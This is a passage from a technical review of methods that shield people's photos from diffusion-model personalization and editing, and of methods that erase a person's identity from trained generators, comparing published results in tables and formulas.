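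But the protection is slight. Clean photos gave an ISM of 0.694 with DreamBooth on CelebA-HQ. AntiPure reduced this by about 12%, and purification alone might have accounted for some of the reduction. All of AntiPure's scores remain above 0.50, the strictest match threshold in the earlier comparison of face recognizers. Yang and colleagues concede that the method may not disguise a person's identity, but they argue that visible flaws in the generated pictures let people recognize them as fake. Those flaws could help someone disprove a picture, but they would not prevent the humiliation it causes. The method also assumes that the defender knows which regeneration model the attacker will use, and Yang and colleagues leave better performance against unknown models to future work.

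HF-ADB, the remaining method in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, puts stronger changes into the finest detail of a photo, which its developers expected to be harder to remove. The noise persisted after purification. However, even before purification, its ISM was 0.65, compared with 0.69 with no protection. A perturbation can survive processing without protecting anyone, so a test has to measure the faces the trained model generates, not just whether the photos still contain noise.

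Glaze's developers released version 2.1 in response to the attacks by Hönig and colleagues, who had found that version 2.0 did not protect against them. Hönig and colleagues say that 2.1 protects against the specific methods in their study, but they give no results for it. Glaze protects artistic style, so it would need separate tests before anyone relied on it for a face. The update also does not protect pictures that artists have already published with an earlier version.

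Pleimling and colleagues consider broader, low-frequency changes more promising, because regeneration tends to preserve large structures. VINE places its watermark in these low frequencies, and in their tests 88% of its watermarks remained detectable after regeneration, far more than for PRC or SIREN. But the marks were concentrated near the edges of the picture, and trimming off a very narrow strip reduced detection to 7%. A better design might spread the marks more evenly, but a protective perturbation has to spoil what a model learns, not just remain detectable as a watermark does. Moving the perturbation out of fine detail may also make it more visible.

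### Marks that a service can check

Another approach assumes that purification will destroy a perturbation and uses the damage as a warning. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (Li, Zong and colleagues, 2025) combines a protective perturbation with a hidden message that breaks when someone processes the photo. A company that offers personalization can check the photo and refuse it if the message is damaged. Li and colleagues report a protection success rate of 100% against attacks with purification. The company would presumably also have to refuse ordinary photos that never carried the message. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use their own devices. Someone who runs an open-weight generator at home can train it on purified photos without submitting them to a company that checks the message. SIREN instead adds a mark that a model learns during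 personalization and reproduces in its pictures, so that an investigator can trace them to the marked photos. The mark has to survive until training, and regeneration reduced successful tracing from 100% to 1.6%.

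## Testing protected photos with clean photos mixed in and with other models

Purification takes an attacker a few seconds per photo. The attacker may not need it if some of the person's photos are unprotected, or if the generator differs from the surrogate model the defender used to compute the perturbation.

### Clean photos in the training set

Le and colleagues used the VGGFace2 dataset to measure the effect of mixing in clean photos. They personalized DreamBooth models on four photos per person, replacing protected photos with clean ones and otherwise keeping the convenient setting. FSS is again the product of the published averages.

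| Clean photos out of four | FDFR | ISM | FSS | FSS with a new portrait prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Under the training prompt, one clean photo undid about 20% of the protection measured by FSS, two undid 55% and three undid 95%. With two clean photos, the ISM of 0.53 was above even the strictest match threshold in the earlier comparison of recognizers, and the detector found a face in 71% of the pictures, so Le and colleagues are generous in calling the defense still effective.

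With $m$ clean photos among $N$, the average gradient in training is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{m}{N}\, g_{clean} + \left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right) g_{prot}$$

where $g_{clean}$ and $g_{prot}$ are the average gradients from the clean and the protected photos. The clean photos teach the face in the ordinary way. If Zheng and colleagues are right that protected photos teach the model a correction for their shared error pattern, the clean photos also work against that correction, because they have no such error to cancel.

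The test always uses four photos in total, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has twenty protected photos and four clean ones. That attacker can discard any photo with a visible perturbation, or keep only those posted before the tool came out, which must be clean. *PersGuard* (2025) cites the weakness of photo protection when attackers also have clean photos as a reason to put the protection in the model instead.

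### Why some photos will stay clean

Most people who start using a protection tool already have years of unprotected photos online. Friends, schools, employers and wedding photographers also post pictures of them. Ten seconds of phone video add about 300 frames, and any protection for those frames would also have to survive video compression.

An attacker may get clean photos even when most of a person's photos are protected. If 90% are protected and the attacker picks four at random, the probability that all four are protected is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. If half are protected, that probability falls to 6%, and the attacker gets at least two clean photos 69% of the time.

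Le and colleagues reply that this problem could be prevented if all social media adopted their system with lawmakers' support. This has some merit, because a platform could protect photos uploaded by friends as well as the person's own, and it could add the perturbation after compressing the photo so that its own compression wouldn't weaken the protection. Speed is no longer a serious obstacle, since PDM takes about a second per photo. Anti-DreamBooth would be awkward to run this way because it needs extra clean photos of each person, so the platform would have to recognize who is in every picture.

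But a platform can't protect files that people have already saved, or pictures that never pass through it. A former partner may have hundreds of such pictures on a phone. Universal adoption would also give attackers a single system to study and a strong reason to build a tool against it. The proposal would probably be most useful for protecting people with few photos online so far, such as children, from strangers who depend on public posts.

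### Changing the method or the version

A defender who has protected every photo still has to guess how the attacker will use them. Le and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time and kept the perturbations from ASPL, their method with a retrained surrogate:

| What the attacker changed | FDFR | ISM | FSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Generator: Stable Diffusion 2.1, surrogate 1.4 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
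| Generator: Stable Diffusion 2.0, surrogate 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| The rare word that stands for the person | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The prompt used in training and generation | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Method: Textual Inversion | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Method: LoRA | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The perturbations worked about as well on other versions of Stable Diffusion as on the surrogate. Computing them on three versions at once lowered the FSS on Stable Diffusion 2.0 from 0.08 to 0.05. Changing the rare word weakened the protection more than changing the version did. The table gives separate unprotected baselines only for Textual Inversion (0.47) and LoRA (0.49), so it doesn't show exactly how much protection survived the other changes.

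These results made transfer between models look easier than it is, because versions 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 belong to one family and encode images in the same way.

### When the encoder changes

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in a photo's latent is approximately

$$\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x) \approx J_{\mathcal{E}}\,\delta$$

where the Jacobian $J_{\mathcal{E}}$ records how each number in the latent responds to each pixel. Random pixel changes of this size barely matter to the encoder. PGD finds the rare combinations that $J_{\mathcal{E}}$ turns into a large or damaging change. Another encoder has a different Jacobian, and to that encoder the same perturbation may be little more than random noise.

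Park and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to protect photos of ten people, then personalized other generators on those photos. SDXL, a larger model from 2023, has a new encoder, new text encoders and a new denoiser. Without protection, FSS was 0.406 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.454 on version 2.1 and 0.662 on SDXL. The table shows how much each protection changed these scores, with a larger drop meaning more protection.

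| Protection | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | -58% | -58% | +4% |
| ACE | -45% | -31% | +6% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | -24% | -26% | +5% |
| CAAT | -18% | -20% | +3% |
| AdvDM | -16% | -19% | +5% |
| PDM | -83% | -83% | -30% |

On SDXL, every older method scored slightly worse than no protection, and PDM lost most of its effect. SDXL also learns faces better to begin with, so switching to it helps an attacker more than PDM hinders them. SDXL trained on photos protected by PDM produced a better likeness (an FSS of 0.461) than Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on clean ones (0.406).

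The new encoder may be only part of the explanation. SDXL works on larger pictures, so the training script enlarged the protected photos first, and resizing alone had already weakened most of these methods. PDM was trained on resized photos, which may be one reason it kept some effect. Park and colleagues suggest training PDM on several surrogate models with different designs, but leave open whether its protection would then carry over to newer generators. Yam and Guo (2025), in *My Face Is Mine, Not Yours*, likewise object that earlier protections against face swapping depend on the architecture and weights of particular models.

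### Protecting the one photo a generator needs

Reference-image generators make the coverage problem worse, because the attacker needs only one clean photo and can ignore the protected ones. But calculating the perturbation for a protected photo is simpler, because the defender doesn't have to predict a training run and only has to corrupt the information the generator extracts from the photo.

*FaceShield* (Jeong, In and colleagues, 2024) explains why older perturbations fail against generators that work from a reference image. Methods such as PhotoGuard and AdvDM attack the latent encoder or the noise estimate, which ordinary diffusion editing depends on. A reference-image generator may instead read the face through a separate encoder, which a perturbation against the latent encoder need not affect.

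Song, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *IDProtector*, attack the separate encoders directly. They trained a network on 190,000 photos to produce a perturbation in a single pass, minimizing

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \cos(e_i, e'_i)$$

where $e_i$ and $e'_i$ are the embeddings that generator $i$ would extract from the clean and the protected photo, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. The sum covers four generators. InstantID reads faces with ArcFace, and the perturbation attacks the other three through CLIP. Since InstantID aligns each face before reading it, training shifts the alignment slightly at random so that the perturbation doesn't depend on an exact position.

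The test used 50 CelebA photos that the network had not seen and a perturbation budget of 9/255. The table gives ISM.

| Generator | No protection | Best of five older methods | IDProtector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.060 |
| IP-Adapter Plus | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.114 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.123 |
| InstantID | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.231 |

Only the InstantID results are strong evidence, because the other three models hardly reproduced the person even from clean photos. ACE, AdvDM, Anti-DreamBooth, PhotoGuard and SimAC left the likeness in InstantID's images almost unchanged, while IDProtector reduced it below most of the match thresholds discussed earlier. ISM is computed with ArcFace, the recognizer that IDProtector attacks, so testing with a second recognizer would have made the result more convincing.

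IDProtector takes 0.17 seconds per photo. With light compression, cropping, added noise or slight warping, ISM on InstantID stayed between 0.22 and 0.25. Regeneration is a much harder test. Song and colleagues concede that the perturbation is not fully invisible.

The paper describes the protection as universal because it also worked on generators that were not part of training. It lowered ISM from 0.572 to 0.193 on StoryMaker and from 0.672 to 0.131 on Jing Gou, a commercial service. But StoryMaker uses ArcFace and CLIP, encoders that were part of training. The one test with a FLUX model shows very little, since its ISM was only 0.054 without protection.

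### Each part of the perturbation covers certain generators

FaceShield is a defense against face swapping, in which software puts a person's face into someone else's picture. Its perturbation simultaneously attacks the CLIP image encoder, the cross-attention in the middle of the denoiser, the MTCNN face detector, and ArcFace. FaceShield also smooths the perturbation and keeps mostly broad patterns, which compression tends to preserve.

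Jeong and colleagues left out one part at a time and measured ISM on 100 pairs of faces. These are the results for DiffFace, a swapping model that relies on ArcFace, and IP-Adapter, which uses CLIP:

| Part left out | DiffFace | IP-Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 0.072 |
| ArcFace | 0.446 | 0.040 |
| CLIP encoder | 0.241 | 0.135 |
| Cross-attention | 0.254 | 0.076 |
| Face detector | 0.231 | 0.047 |

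Without its attack on ArcFace, FaceShield was hardly better on DiffFace than four older methods, which scored about 0.47. On IP-Adapter, leaving out that attack improved the protection, probably because all four parts of FaceShield share one perturbation budget. A defender who prepares for more generators has less of the budget for each, and a future generator with a new face encoder might still defeat the protection.

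FaceShield still protected photos fairly well after compression, though ISM on IP-Adapter rose from 0.072 to 0.112. In a study, 100 participants rated how much the faces in face swaps differed from the real person on a seven-point scale. Swaps made from FaceShield photos scored between 5.8 and 6.6, while swaps made from photos with the older protections scored between 2.4 and 5.3.

### Letting the edit succeed without the person

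An instruction-based editor takes a photo and a request such as "put her in a police uniform". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay*, argue that no single perturbation can block every possible request. Their method, FaceLock, lets the editor carry out the request but tries to make the result show somebody else. It minimizes

$$s\big(\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)),\,x\big) - \lambda\, d\big(\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)),\,x\big)$$

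where $s$ is a face recognizer's similarity score and $d$ is the distance between features from an image recognition network. Both compare the original with the protected photo after it has passed through the editor's encoder and decoder. That detour is essential. When the perturbation attacked only the recognizer, the edited faces still had a similarity of 0.667, compared with 0.380 when the calculation included the encoder and decoder.

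On InstructPix2Pix, an editor based on Stable Diffusion, average similarity to the real person was 0.833 without protection, 0.590 with PhotoGuard and 0.315 with FaceLock. The difference between the two methods was largest for requests that changed only the background, which most resemble placing someone in a compromising scene. For these requests, similarity was 0.837 with PhotoGuard and 0.362 with FaceLock.

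In a separate test, ordinary JPEG compression (quality 75) raised FaceLock's score from 0.308 to 0.624, undoing about 60% of the protection. Sun and colleagues seemed to find FaceLock more robust, but they used SSIM, which compares whole pictures, and a face can become recognizable again while the rest of the picture still looks different. Wang and colleagues show a related problem with a request for a hat. The editor added one, but this scored as a better defense on SSIM than an edit that really failed, because the hat was a different color from the one in the edit of the unprotected photo. For the same reason, FaceShield's high SSIM in the tests by Sun and colleagues doesn't prove that it failed to change the face.

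### Perturbations that help the edit

*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (Tang, Ayambem and colleagues, 2025) reports that protection can make an edit follow the prompt more closely. The researchers edited everyday photos with Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without PhotoGuard, and scored how well each result matched the prompt. For prompts close to the original caption, edits of the protected photo matched at least as well as edits of the unprotected one in 54 to 62% of cases, depending on the scoring model. The range was 62 to 68% for unrelated prompts and 68 to 78% for requests to change the style. For artworks protected with Mist and Glaze, it was 54 to 57%.

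Their explanation is that a perturbation leaves the latent noisier, so the editor replaces more of the picture with content based on the prompt. Random noise had the same effect, which supports this explanation.

The study didn't test whether the edited photos still looked like the person. An edit that follows the text more closely may keep less of the original face, which is the outcome FaceLock relies on. The finding is therefore a stronger objection to protections that try to block the requested edit than to FaceLock. An attacker who wants a picture of a particular person in a particular scene needs both the likeness and the scene, so an evaluation should measure them separately.

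### The open-weight editors of 2026

Recent editors combine a reference-image generator and an instruction-based editor in one model. FLUX.2, for example, has 32 billion parameters and works much like FLUX.1 Kontext. Both repeatedly use attention to bring details from the reference photo into the canvas (the image being generated).

Two recent methods disrupt this transfer. Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, developed a perturbation that makes the canvas pay less attention to the reference. They concentrate it on the early denoising steps and on the parts of the transformer that transfer most of the information, and report that it consistently blocked unwanted edits on FLUX.1 Kontext and Step1X-Edit. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, try to make the attention less selective instead. If $w_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, they maximize

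$$\sum_{i,\,j} w_{ij}\,\log\frac{1}{w_{ij}}$$

over all pairs of a canvas token and a reference token, in both directions. This quantity, the entropy, grows when attention spreads over many tokens. An eye on the canvas then takes its details from all over the photo instead of mainly from the corresponding eye. The defender computes the perturbation with an empty instruction, so she doesn't have to guess the attacker's request.

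Grebe and colleagues compared four protections on pictures of synthetic people, computing each perturbation on the same editor that the attacker would use. Human raters counted an edit as successful only if it fulfilled the request, preserved the person's identity and had no artifacts that made it unconvincing. LPIPS estimates how different the protected photo looks from the original, with 0 meaning identical. These are the results for FLUX.2:

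| Protection | Successful edits within the photo | Successful edits with a new scene | LPIPS, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 89% | 0 |
| PhotoGuard | 11% | 7% | 0.22 |
| EditShield | 13% | 6% | 0.16 |
| DeContext | 38% | 51% | 0.21 |
| VETO | 1% | 7% | 0.05 |

Even PhotoGuard, a method from 2023, stopped most edits once the defender recomputed its perturbation for FLUX.2's encoder, although the change to the photo was much more visible than VETO's. Protection was weaker on FIBO-Edit, another open-weight editor. For edits that changed the scene, 59% succeeded without protection, 41% with PhotoGuard, 35% with DeContext and 29% with EditShield, even though PhotoGuard and EditShield had larger perturbation budgets than on FLUX.2. An edit with ugly artifacts could count as a failure even if the person was still recognizable, so these rates probably overstate how well the methods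 protect identity.

VETO's perturbations still worked on fine-tuned and faster versions of the same editor, but Grebe and colleagues computed new perturbations for a different editor. *Copying As Defense* (2026), which aims to make an editor copy the protected photo instead of changing it, also adapts all four of its methods to each of two editors. A person publishing a photo can't use a separate perturbation for every editor, because strangers will download one file and use it with whichever editor they like.

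Photos may also be shrunk before a model edits them. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) added published protections to photos of about one megapixel, then shrank the photos before editing them. It measured protection as the LPIPS difference that the perturbation made to the edited picture. On three FLUX.2 models, the worst-case difference was at most 0.097, so the protection had almost disappeared. Accounting for random transformations when computing the Mist perturbation raised the worst-case difference to between 0.166 and 0.192.

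The study's own method, SRIM, reached an LPIPS score of 0.463 on a FLUX.2 model with 4 billion parameters. The same protected photos scored 0.450 on a 9-billion-parameter version and 0.386 on the full-sized model, so the protection still worked on larger FLUX.2 models but weakened as model size increased. LPIPS measures how much the edited picture changed, and a large change can still leave the person recognizable.

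## Removing a person from a trained model

A perturbation protects only one file, so an attacker can get around it by finding a clean photo of the same person. In identity unlearning, a developer instead changes the generator so that it no longer draws that person, whichever photo or prompt a user supplies. The most thorough method would be to delete the person's pictures from the training data and retrain the model, but doing this for every request would be far too expensive. It also might not work, because a generator that accepts a reference photo can draw people who were never in its training data. Developers therefore adjust the trained model instead.

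Most methods keep a frozen copy of the original generator and train a second copy against it. If $f_\theta(c)$ is the model's output for a condition $c$, such as a name or a photo, the objective has roughly this form:

$$\lVert f_\theta(c_f) - f_{\theta^*}(c_a)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(c_r) - f_{\theta^*}(c_r)\rVert^2$$

The original weights are $\theta^*$ and the new ones are $\theta$. The condition $c_f$ stands for the person to remove, $c_a$ for whatever replaces that person, and $c_r$ for other people. The left-hand term trains the model to respond to $c_f$ as the original model responds to $c_a$. The right-hand term keeps its output for $c_r$ unchanged. The developer has to choose $c_f$, $c_a$, and the people in $c_r$, and decide which weights may change.

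### Erasing a name

If a celebrity's name is enough to produce her face, the name can serve as $c_f$. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method from 2023, removes a name without choosing a replacement. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, write its training target as

$$v_{target} = v_{\theta^*}(z_t\mid\varnothing) - \gamma\left[v_{\theta^*}(z_t\mid c) - v_{\theta^*}(z_t\mid\varnothing)\right]$$

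Here $v$ is the denoiser's output for the noisy latent $z_t$, $c$ is a prompt containing the person's name, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, and $\gamma$ is a number greater than 1. The bracketed term is what the name adds to the output, so the target is the empty-prompt output shifted away from the person.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, calculates new cross-attention weights in a single step instead of training them. MACE (mass concept erasure), also from 2024, edits cross-attention to remove many concepts from one model. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) still uses both as baselines on FLUX.1.

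GEM combines a replacement with a push away from the person. Let $d_{pos}$ be the distance between the new model's output for the name and the original model's output for a harmless replacement prompt. Let $d_{neg}$ be the distance between the new and the original output for the name. The loss is

$$L_{GEM} = \max\left(0,\; d_{pos} - \eta\, d_{neg}\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. Once the loss reaches zero, training has no reason to push the output any further. GEM trains only on the early denoising steps, which influence the picture most.

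Grebe and colleagues removed Albert Einstein from FLUX.1 and, in a separate run, Angela Merkel. They generated 100 pictures per test and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify who was in them. To measure side effects, they ran the same test on Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which Gemini recognized the person. EraseFlow is an earlier method that trains on whole sequences of denoising steps.

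| Method | Einstein, after his removal | The three others | Merkel, after her removal | The three others | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| ESD | 1 | 55 | 0 | 68 | 6:27 |
| UCE | 0 | 77 | 0 | 73 | 0:12 |
| EraseFlow | 2 | 58 | 0 | 17 | 5:15 |
| GEM | 1 | 83 | 0 | 75 | 1:23 |

Every method removed the target almost completely, so they differ mainly in their side effects. Even after GEM removed Merkel, a quarter of the pictures of Mandela, Clinton and Obama were no longer recognizable as them. After EraseFlow removed her, most were unrecognizable. GEM's lead over UCE after Merkel's removal is less than two points, too small to mean much with this many pictures. Grebe and colleagues measured forgetting only with ordinary prompts, not with deliberate attempts to get around the removal.

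A single keyword may describe a person too narrowly. For example, the training data contains far more pictures of Thandiwe Newton under another spelling of her first name. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) therefore replaces the keyword with varied prompts. It removes ten celebrities at once, checks the removal on 2,000 pictures generated from prompts at eight levels of complexity, and tests whether the model can still depict 15 other celebrities on 1,500 prompts. A vision-language model rates each resemblance from 0 to 4. The varied prompts improved both forgetting and retention compared with keyword-based methods. Adding them to Receler, an older method that removes one concept at a time, raised the resemblance score for retained celebrities by about 8.5%.

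Removing one celebrity also affects a model's pictures of others because the generator uses the same general features of faces to draw all of them. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) tries to separate what is specific to one person from the structure that faces share. Its method, CARE, removed Bruce Lee with less effect on four other celebrities than an earlier method, AdaVD. The effect was measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The FID was 13.1 with AdaVD and 5.9 with CARE for Tom Cruise, 6.7 and 3.3 for Marilyn Monroe, 6.4 and 5.1 for Anne Hathaway, and 5.1 and 4.4 for Melania Trump. Cruise, the only man among the four, had the highest value under both methods. This may mean that removal has more effect on people who resemble the removed person, but four celebrities are too few to establish that,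 and FID compares whole pictures rather than faces.

### Erasing a face from one photo

A model has no name for a private person, but developers can use photos of her to specify whom to remove. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) defined the task of removing a person from a generator using one photo of her in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*. They worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture in one pass. Their main test used EG3D, a GAN that can show the same face from different angles.

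A separate inversion network finds the code $w_u$ from which the image generator EG3D reproduces a given photo of a person, even if that person was not in the training data. The code represents the person, so removing them means changing the generator so that it produces someone else from $w_u$.

The average face seems a natural replacement, but someone who already looks fairly average would hardly change. Seo and colleagues' method, GUIDE, goes past the average and out the other side. If $\bar{w}$ is the average code and $w_{id} = w_u - \bar{w}$ is what distinguishes the person from it, the replacement is

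$$w_t = \bar{w} - d\,\frac{w_{id}}{\lVert w_{id}\rVert_2}$$

with $d = 30$. Suppose a face lies 5 units from the average. Replacing it with the average face would be a shift of 5 units, which may leave the person recognizable, while GUIDE's replacement is 35 units away. At much larger distances, the replacement itself stops looking like a face.

Training then minimizes the sum of three losses. The local loss makes the generator produce the replacement when it receives the person's code. The adjacency loss does the same for nearby codes, because other photos of the person have slightly different codes. The preservation loss keeps faces generated from randomly chosen codes unchanged.

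Seo and colleagues tested whether GUIDE removes the person and not just the photo by using other photos of the same people from CelebA-HQ, a dataset that EG3D was not trained on. The similarity scores compare faces generated from the same code before and after unlearning, so an unchanged face would score 1. FID compares the generator's overall output before and after unlearning. Each row adds one component to the row above.

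| Version | Similarity, photo used | Similarity, other photos | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average face as replacement | 0.12 | 0.28 | 9.5 |
| Replacement beyond the average | 0.02 | 0.15 | 13.0 |
| With adjacency loss | 0.01 | 0.14 | 13.6 |
| With preservation loss (GUIDE) | 0.03 | 0.17 | 7.9 |

The choice of replacement accounts for nearly all the forgetting. The adjacency loss adds little here, although it lowered the score for other photos from 0.28 to 0.21 when the replacement was the average face. Using a replacement beyond the average face also damaged the generator more, but the preservation loss then repaired this damage.

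### Removing many people from one generator

A developer who honors one removal request will get more. In *SUGAR*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested GUIDE on removing up to 50 people and found that the faces of people it should have kept also lost their likeness.

SUGAR gives each removed person a replacement of her own. It trains a small network $\mathcal{T}$ to choose the direction in which to move:

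$$w_t = \bar{w} - d\,\frac{\mathcal{T}(w_{id})}{\lVert \mathcal{T}(w_{id})\rVert}$$

The network learns to find a face with similar overall structure that a recognizer and a perceptual measure both judge to be different. SUGAR also limits how far important weights may move, using a penalty from research on learning new tasks without forgetting old ones:

$$L_{ewc} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

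The importance $F_i$ is an estimate of how strongly weight $i$ affects faces near the removed one, since those faces are the most likely to change by accident.

The CelebA-HQ scores below again compare faces generated from the same code before and after unlearning, so a low score is good for removed people and bad for the others.

| People removed | GUIDE: removed | GUIDE: others | SUGAR: removed | SUGAR: others |
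|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

SUGAR preserves other people's likenesses much better but removes its targets less thoroughly. After one removal, the target's face still has a similarity of 0.33 to the old one, which several of the recognizers compared earlier would accept as a match. After 50 removals, the people meant to be kept score only 0.35. The supplement to *SUGAR* (2026) reports 0.47 for others after 100 removals and 0.41 after 200, against 0.14 and 0.10 with GUIDE. Both SUGAR scores are higher than its 0.35 after 50 removals, so the tests probably used different faces.

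Much of SUGAR's advantage comes from its learned replacements, which require a smaller change than the average face does. In the supplement's tests, removing the weight penalty lowered the score for other people only from 0.590 to 0.581. Using the average face instead of the learned replacements lowered it to 0.324, and lowered the score for removed people from 0.35 to 0.05.

People may still see the smaller change as a different person. About 60 participants looked at real photos of someone and were asked to pick the matching face from five generated ones, or to answer that none matched. The wrong choices were faces of similar-looking people of the same race and sex. For removed people, 80 to 100% of participants failed to find the match under either method. For people who should have stayed, participants found the match 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. Each question got only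 six or seven answers, but the gap between the two methods is too large to depend on a few responses.

Nguyen and colleagues describe GUIDE's replacement as the average face in some places and as a point beyond it in others, so it is unclear which version they compared. They also raise a privacy problem that similarity scores don't detect. If a generator produces nearly the same face for everyone removed from it, anyone can submit a photo and find out whether the person in it asked for removal. In their tests, the faces of people removed with GUIDE formed a visible cluster, while those of people removed with SUGAR mixed with the rest.

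Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LEGATO*, keep GUIDE's replacement and change how the generator reaches it. They freeze EG3D's weights and insert small networks between its stages. Each network moves the internal features $h$ toward the replacement in several small steps:

$$h(t+1) = h(t) + \Delta t\; g(h(t), t)$$

The trained function $g$ gives the direction of each step, and $\Delta t$ gives its size. The steps numerically approximate a continuous path defined by a neural ordinary differential equation. An extra loss penalizes sudden changes of direction between steps. LEGATO trains 1.5 million parameters, compared with 28.2 million for GUIDE.

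On CelebA-HQ, LEGATO reduced similarity on other photos of the removed person to 0.18, compared with 0.23 for GUIDE, and FID to 6.1, compared with 7.4. An ordinary LoRA-style add-on of the same size reached a lower similarity of 0.16, but its FID was 7.1. Small add-ons seem to account for the better forgetting, and the continuous path mainly for the better preservation.

With three people to remove, LEGATO scored 0.20 on other photos of them, while GUIDE's score rose to 0.47, meaning that it failed to forget them. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, GUIDE did forget several people, but it damaged the model's images of everyone else. The experiments may have applied GUIDE differently, and neither result alone reliably shows how it behaves with many removal requests.

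Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a continuous path never takes two different people to the same point, so removing one should not interfere with another. Their software takes four separate steps instead, so the proof does not automatically apply to it. Two different points can also produce faces that look alike. The paper presents step size as a control for how strongly the model forgets, but in their test, raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered similarity on other photos only from 0.18 to 0.15.

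### Erasing a face embedding

Attackers now mostly use generators other than GANs. Arc2Face, a diffusion model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, generates a face from an ArcFace embedding, which replaces one word in a fixed prompt. An attacker can compute such an embedding from any photo. *PIU* (Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) uses the embedding to represent the person to be removed and adapts ESD's objective to it.

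ESD steers toward the output for an empty prompt. In Arc2Face, that output is still a generic face, and steering toward it can change features unrelated to identity. PIU steers toward a chosen person, the anchor. If $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_f$ are the original model's noise estimates for the anchor and for the person to remove, the training target is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_a + \eta\,(\epsilon_a - \epsilon_f)$$

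With $\eta = 0$, the model learns to draw the anchor. In a test on ten people, this left an ISM of 0.56 to the removed person, and $\eta = 1$ lowered it to 0.34. Larger values make the model forget more of the person but eventually degrade the images. A second loss keeps the model's output for other people unchanged.

If the anchor resembles the removed person too closely, the two outputs barely differ and training has little to change. If it is too far from the person in the embedding space, the model can produce unrealistic faces. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues chose a cosine similarity of about 0.2. At 0.1 the forgetting was stronger but the pictures were worse, and at 0.3 the forgetting was weaker.

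The anchor is another person in the dataset. Anyone who submits the removed woman's photo then gets a face that looks more like that other person, so a company using PIU should probably choose a synthetic face as the anchor.

PIU trains only the cross-attention layers whose activations differ most from person to person, about 4% of the model. Training all the weights removed the target's likeness more thoroughly, with an ISM of 0.13, but ISM for other people fell to 0.29, compared with 0.71 when only the selected layers were trained.

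In the main test, PIU removed each of 50 people in CelebA-HQ from a separate copy of the original model. Each person had 15 photos on average, and PIU trained on about two thirds of those photos. The table gives ISM for the removed person and for other people.

| Method | What it was designed for | Removed person | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | Removing particular training images | 0.59 | 0.58 |
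| UCE | Removing named concepts | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID | Removing people | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | Removing people | 0.31 | 0.72 |

UCE removed Einstein and Merkel by name, but it works poorly here because embeddings lie in a continuous space, where each one is surrounded by others of the same person. PIU handles this by also training on random mixtures of the person's embeddings. It barely changes the model's output for other people, but the removed person's average similarity score of 0.31 is still above some match thresholds. ArcFace both supplies the embeddings and computes these scores, the same weakness as in IDProtector's test, so Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues also ran a second recognizer, AdaFace.

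### Changing only the image encoder

FastComposer and PhotoMaker generate portraits from reference images. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, change the encoder that processes the photo without changing the denoiser. A developer can use the changed encoder in every generator with the same encoder design.

Their method, IREU, needs one photo per person and first works out which parts of the encoder's output carry identity:

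1. Use face-swapping software to put another person's face into the photo, leaving the rest of the picture as it was.
2. Encode the original photo as $z$ and the swapped one as $z_s$, and compute the difference $\Delta z = z - z_s$.
3. Mark the 40% of entries with the largest differences in a mask $\mathcal{M}$, and treat the rest as unrelated to identity.
4. Train the encoder to output $z + \alpha(\mathcal{M}\odot\Delta z)$ for the photo, with $\alpha = 100$, and to leave its output for other people's photos unchanged.

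The new output is far from both the original face and the swapped one, so IREU doesn't turn the person into anyone in particular. The choice of the other face matters only moderately. For the same photo, the masks from ten different faces overlapped by about 70%, compared with 40% expected by chance.

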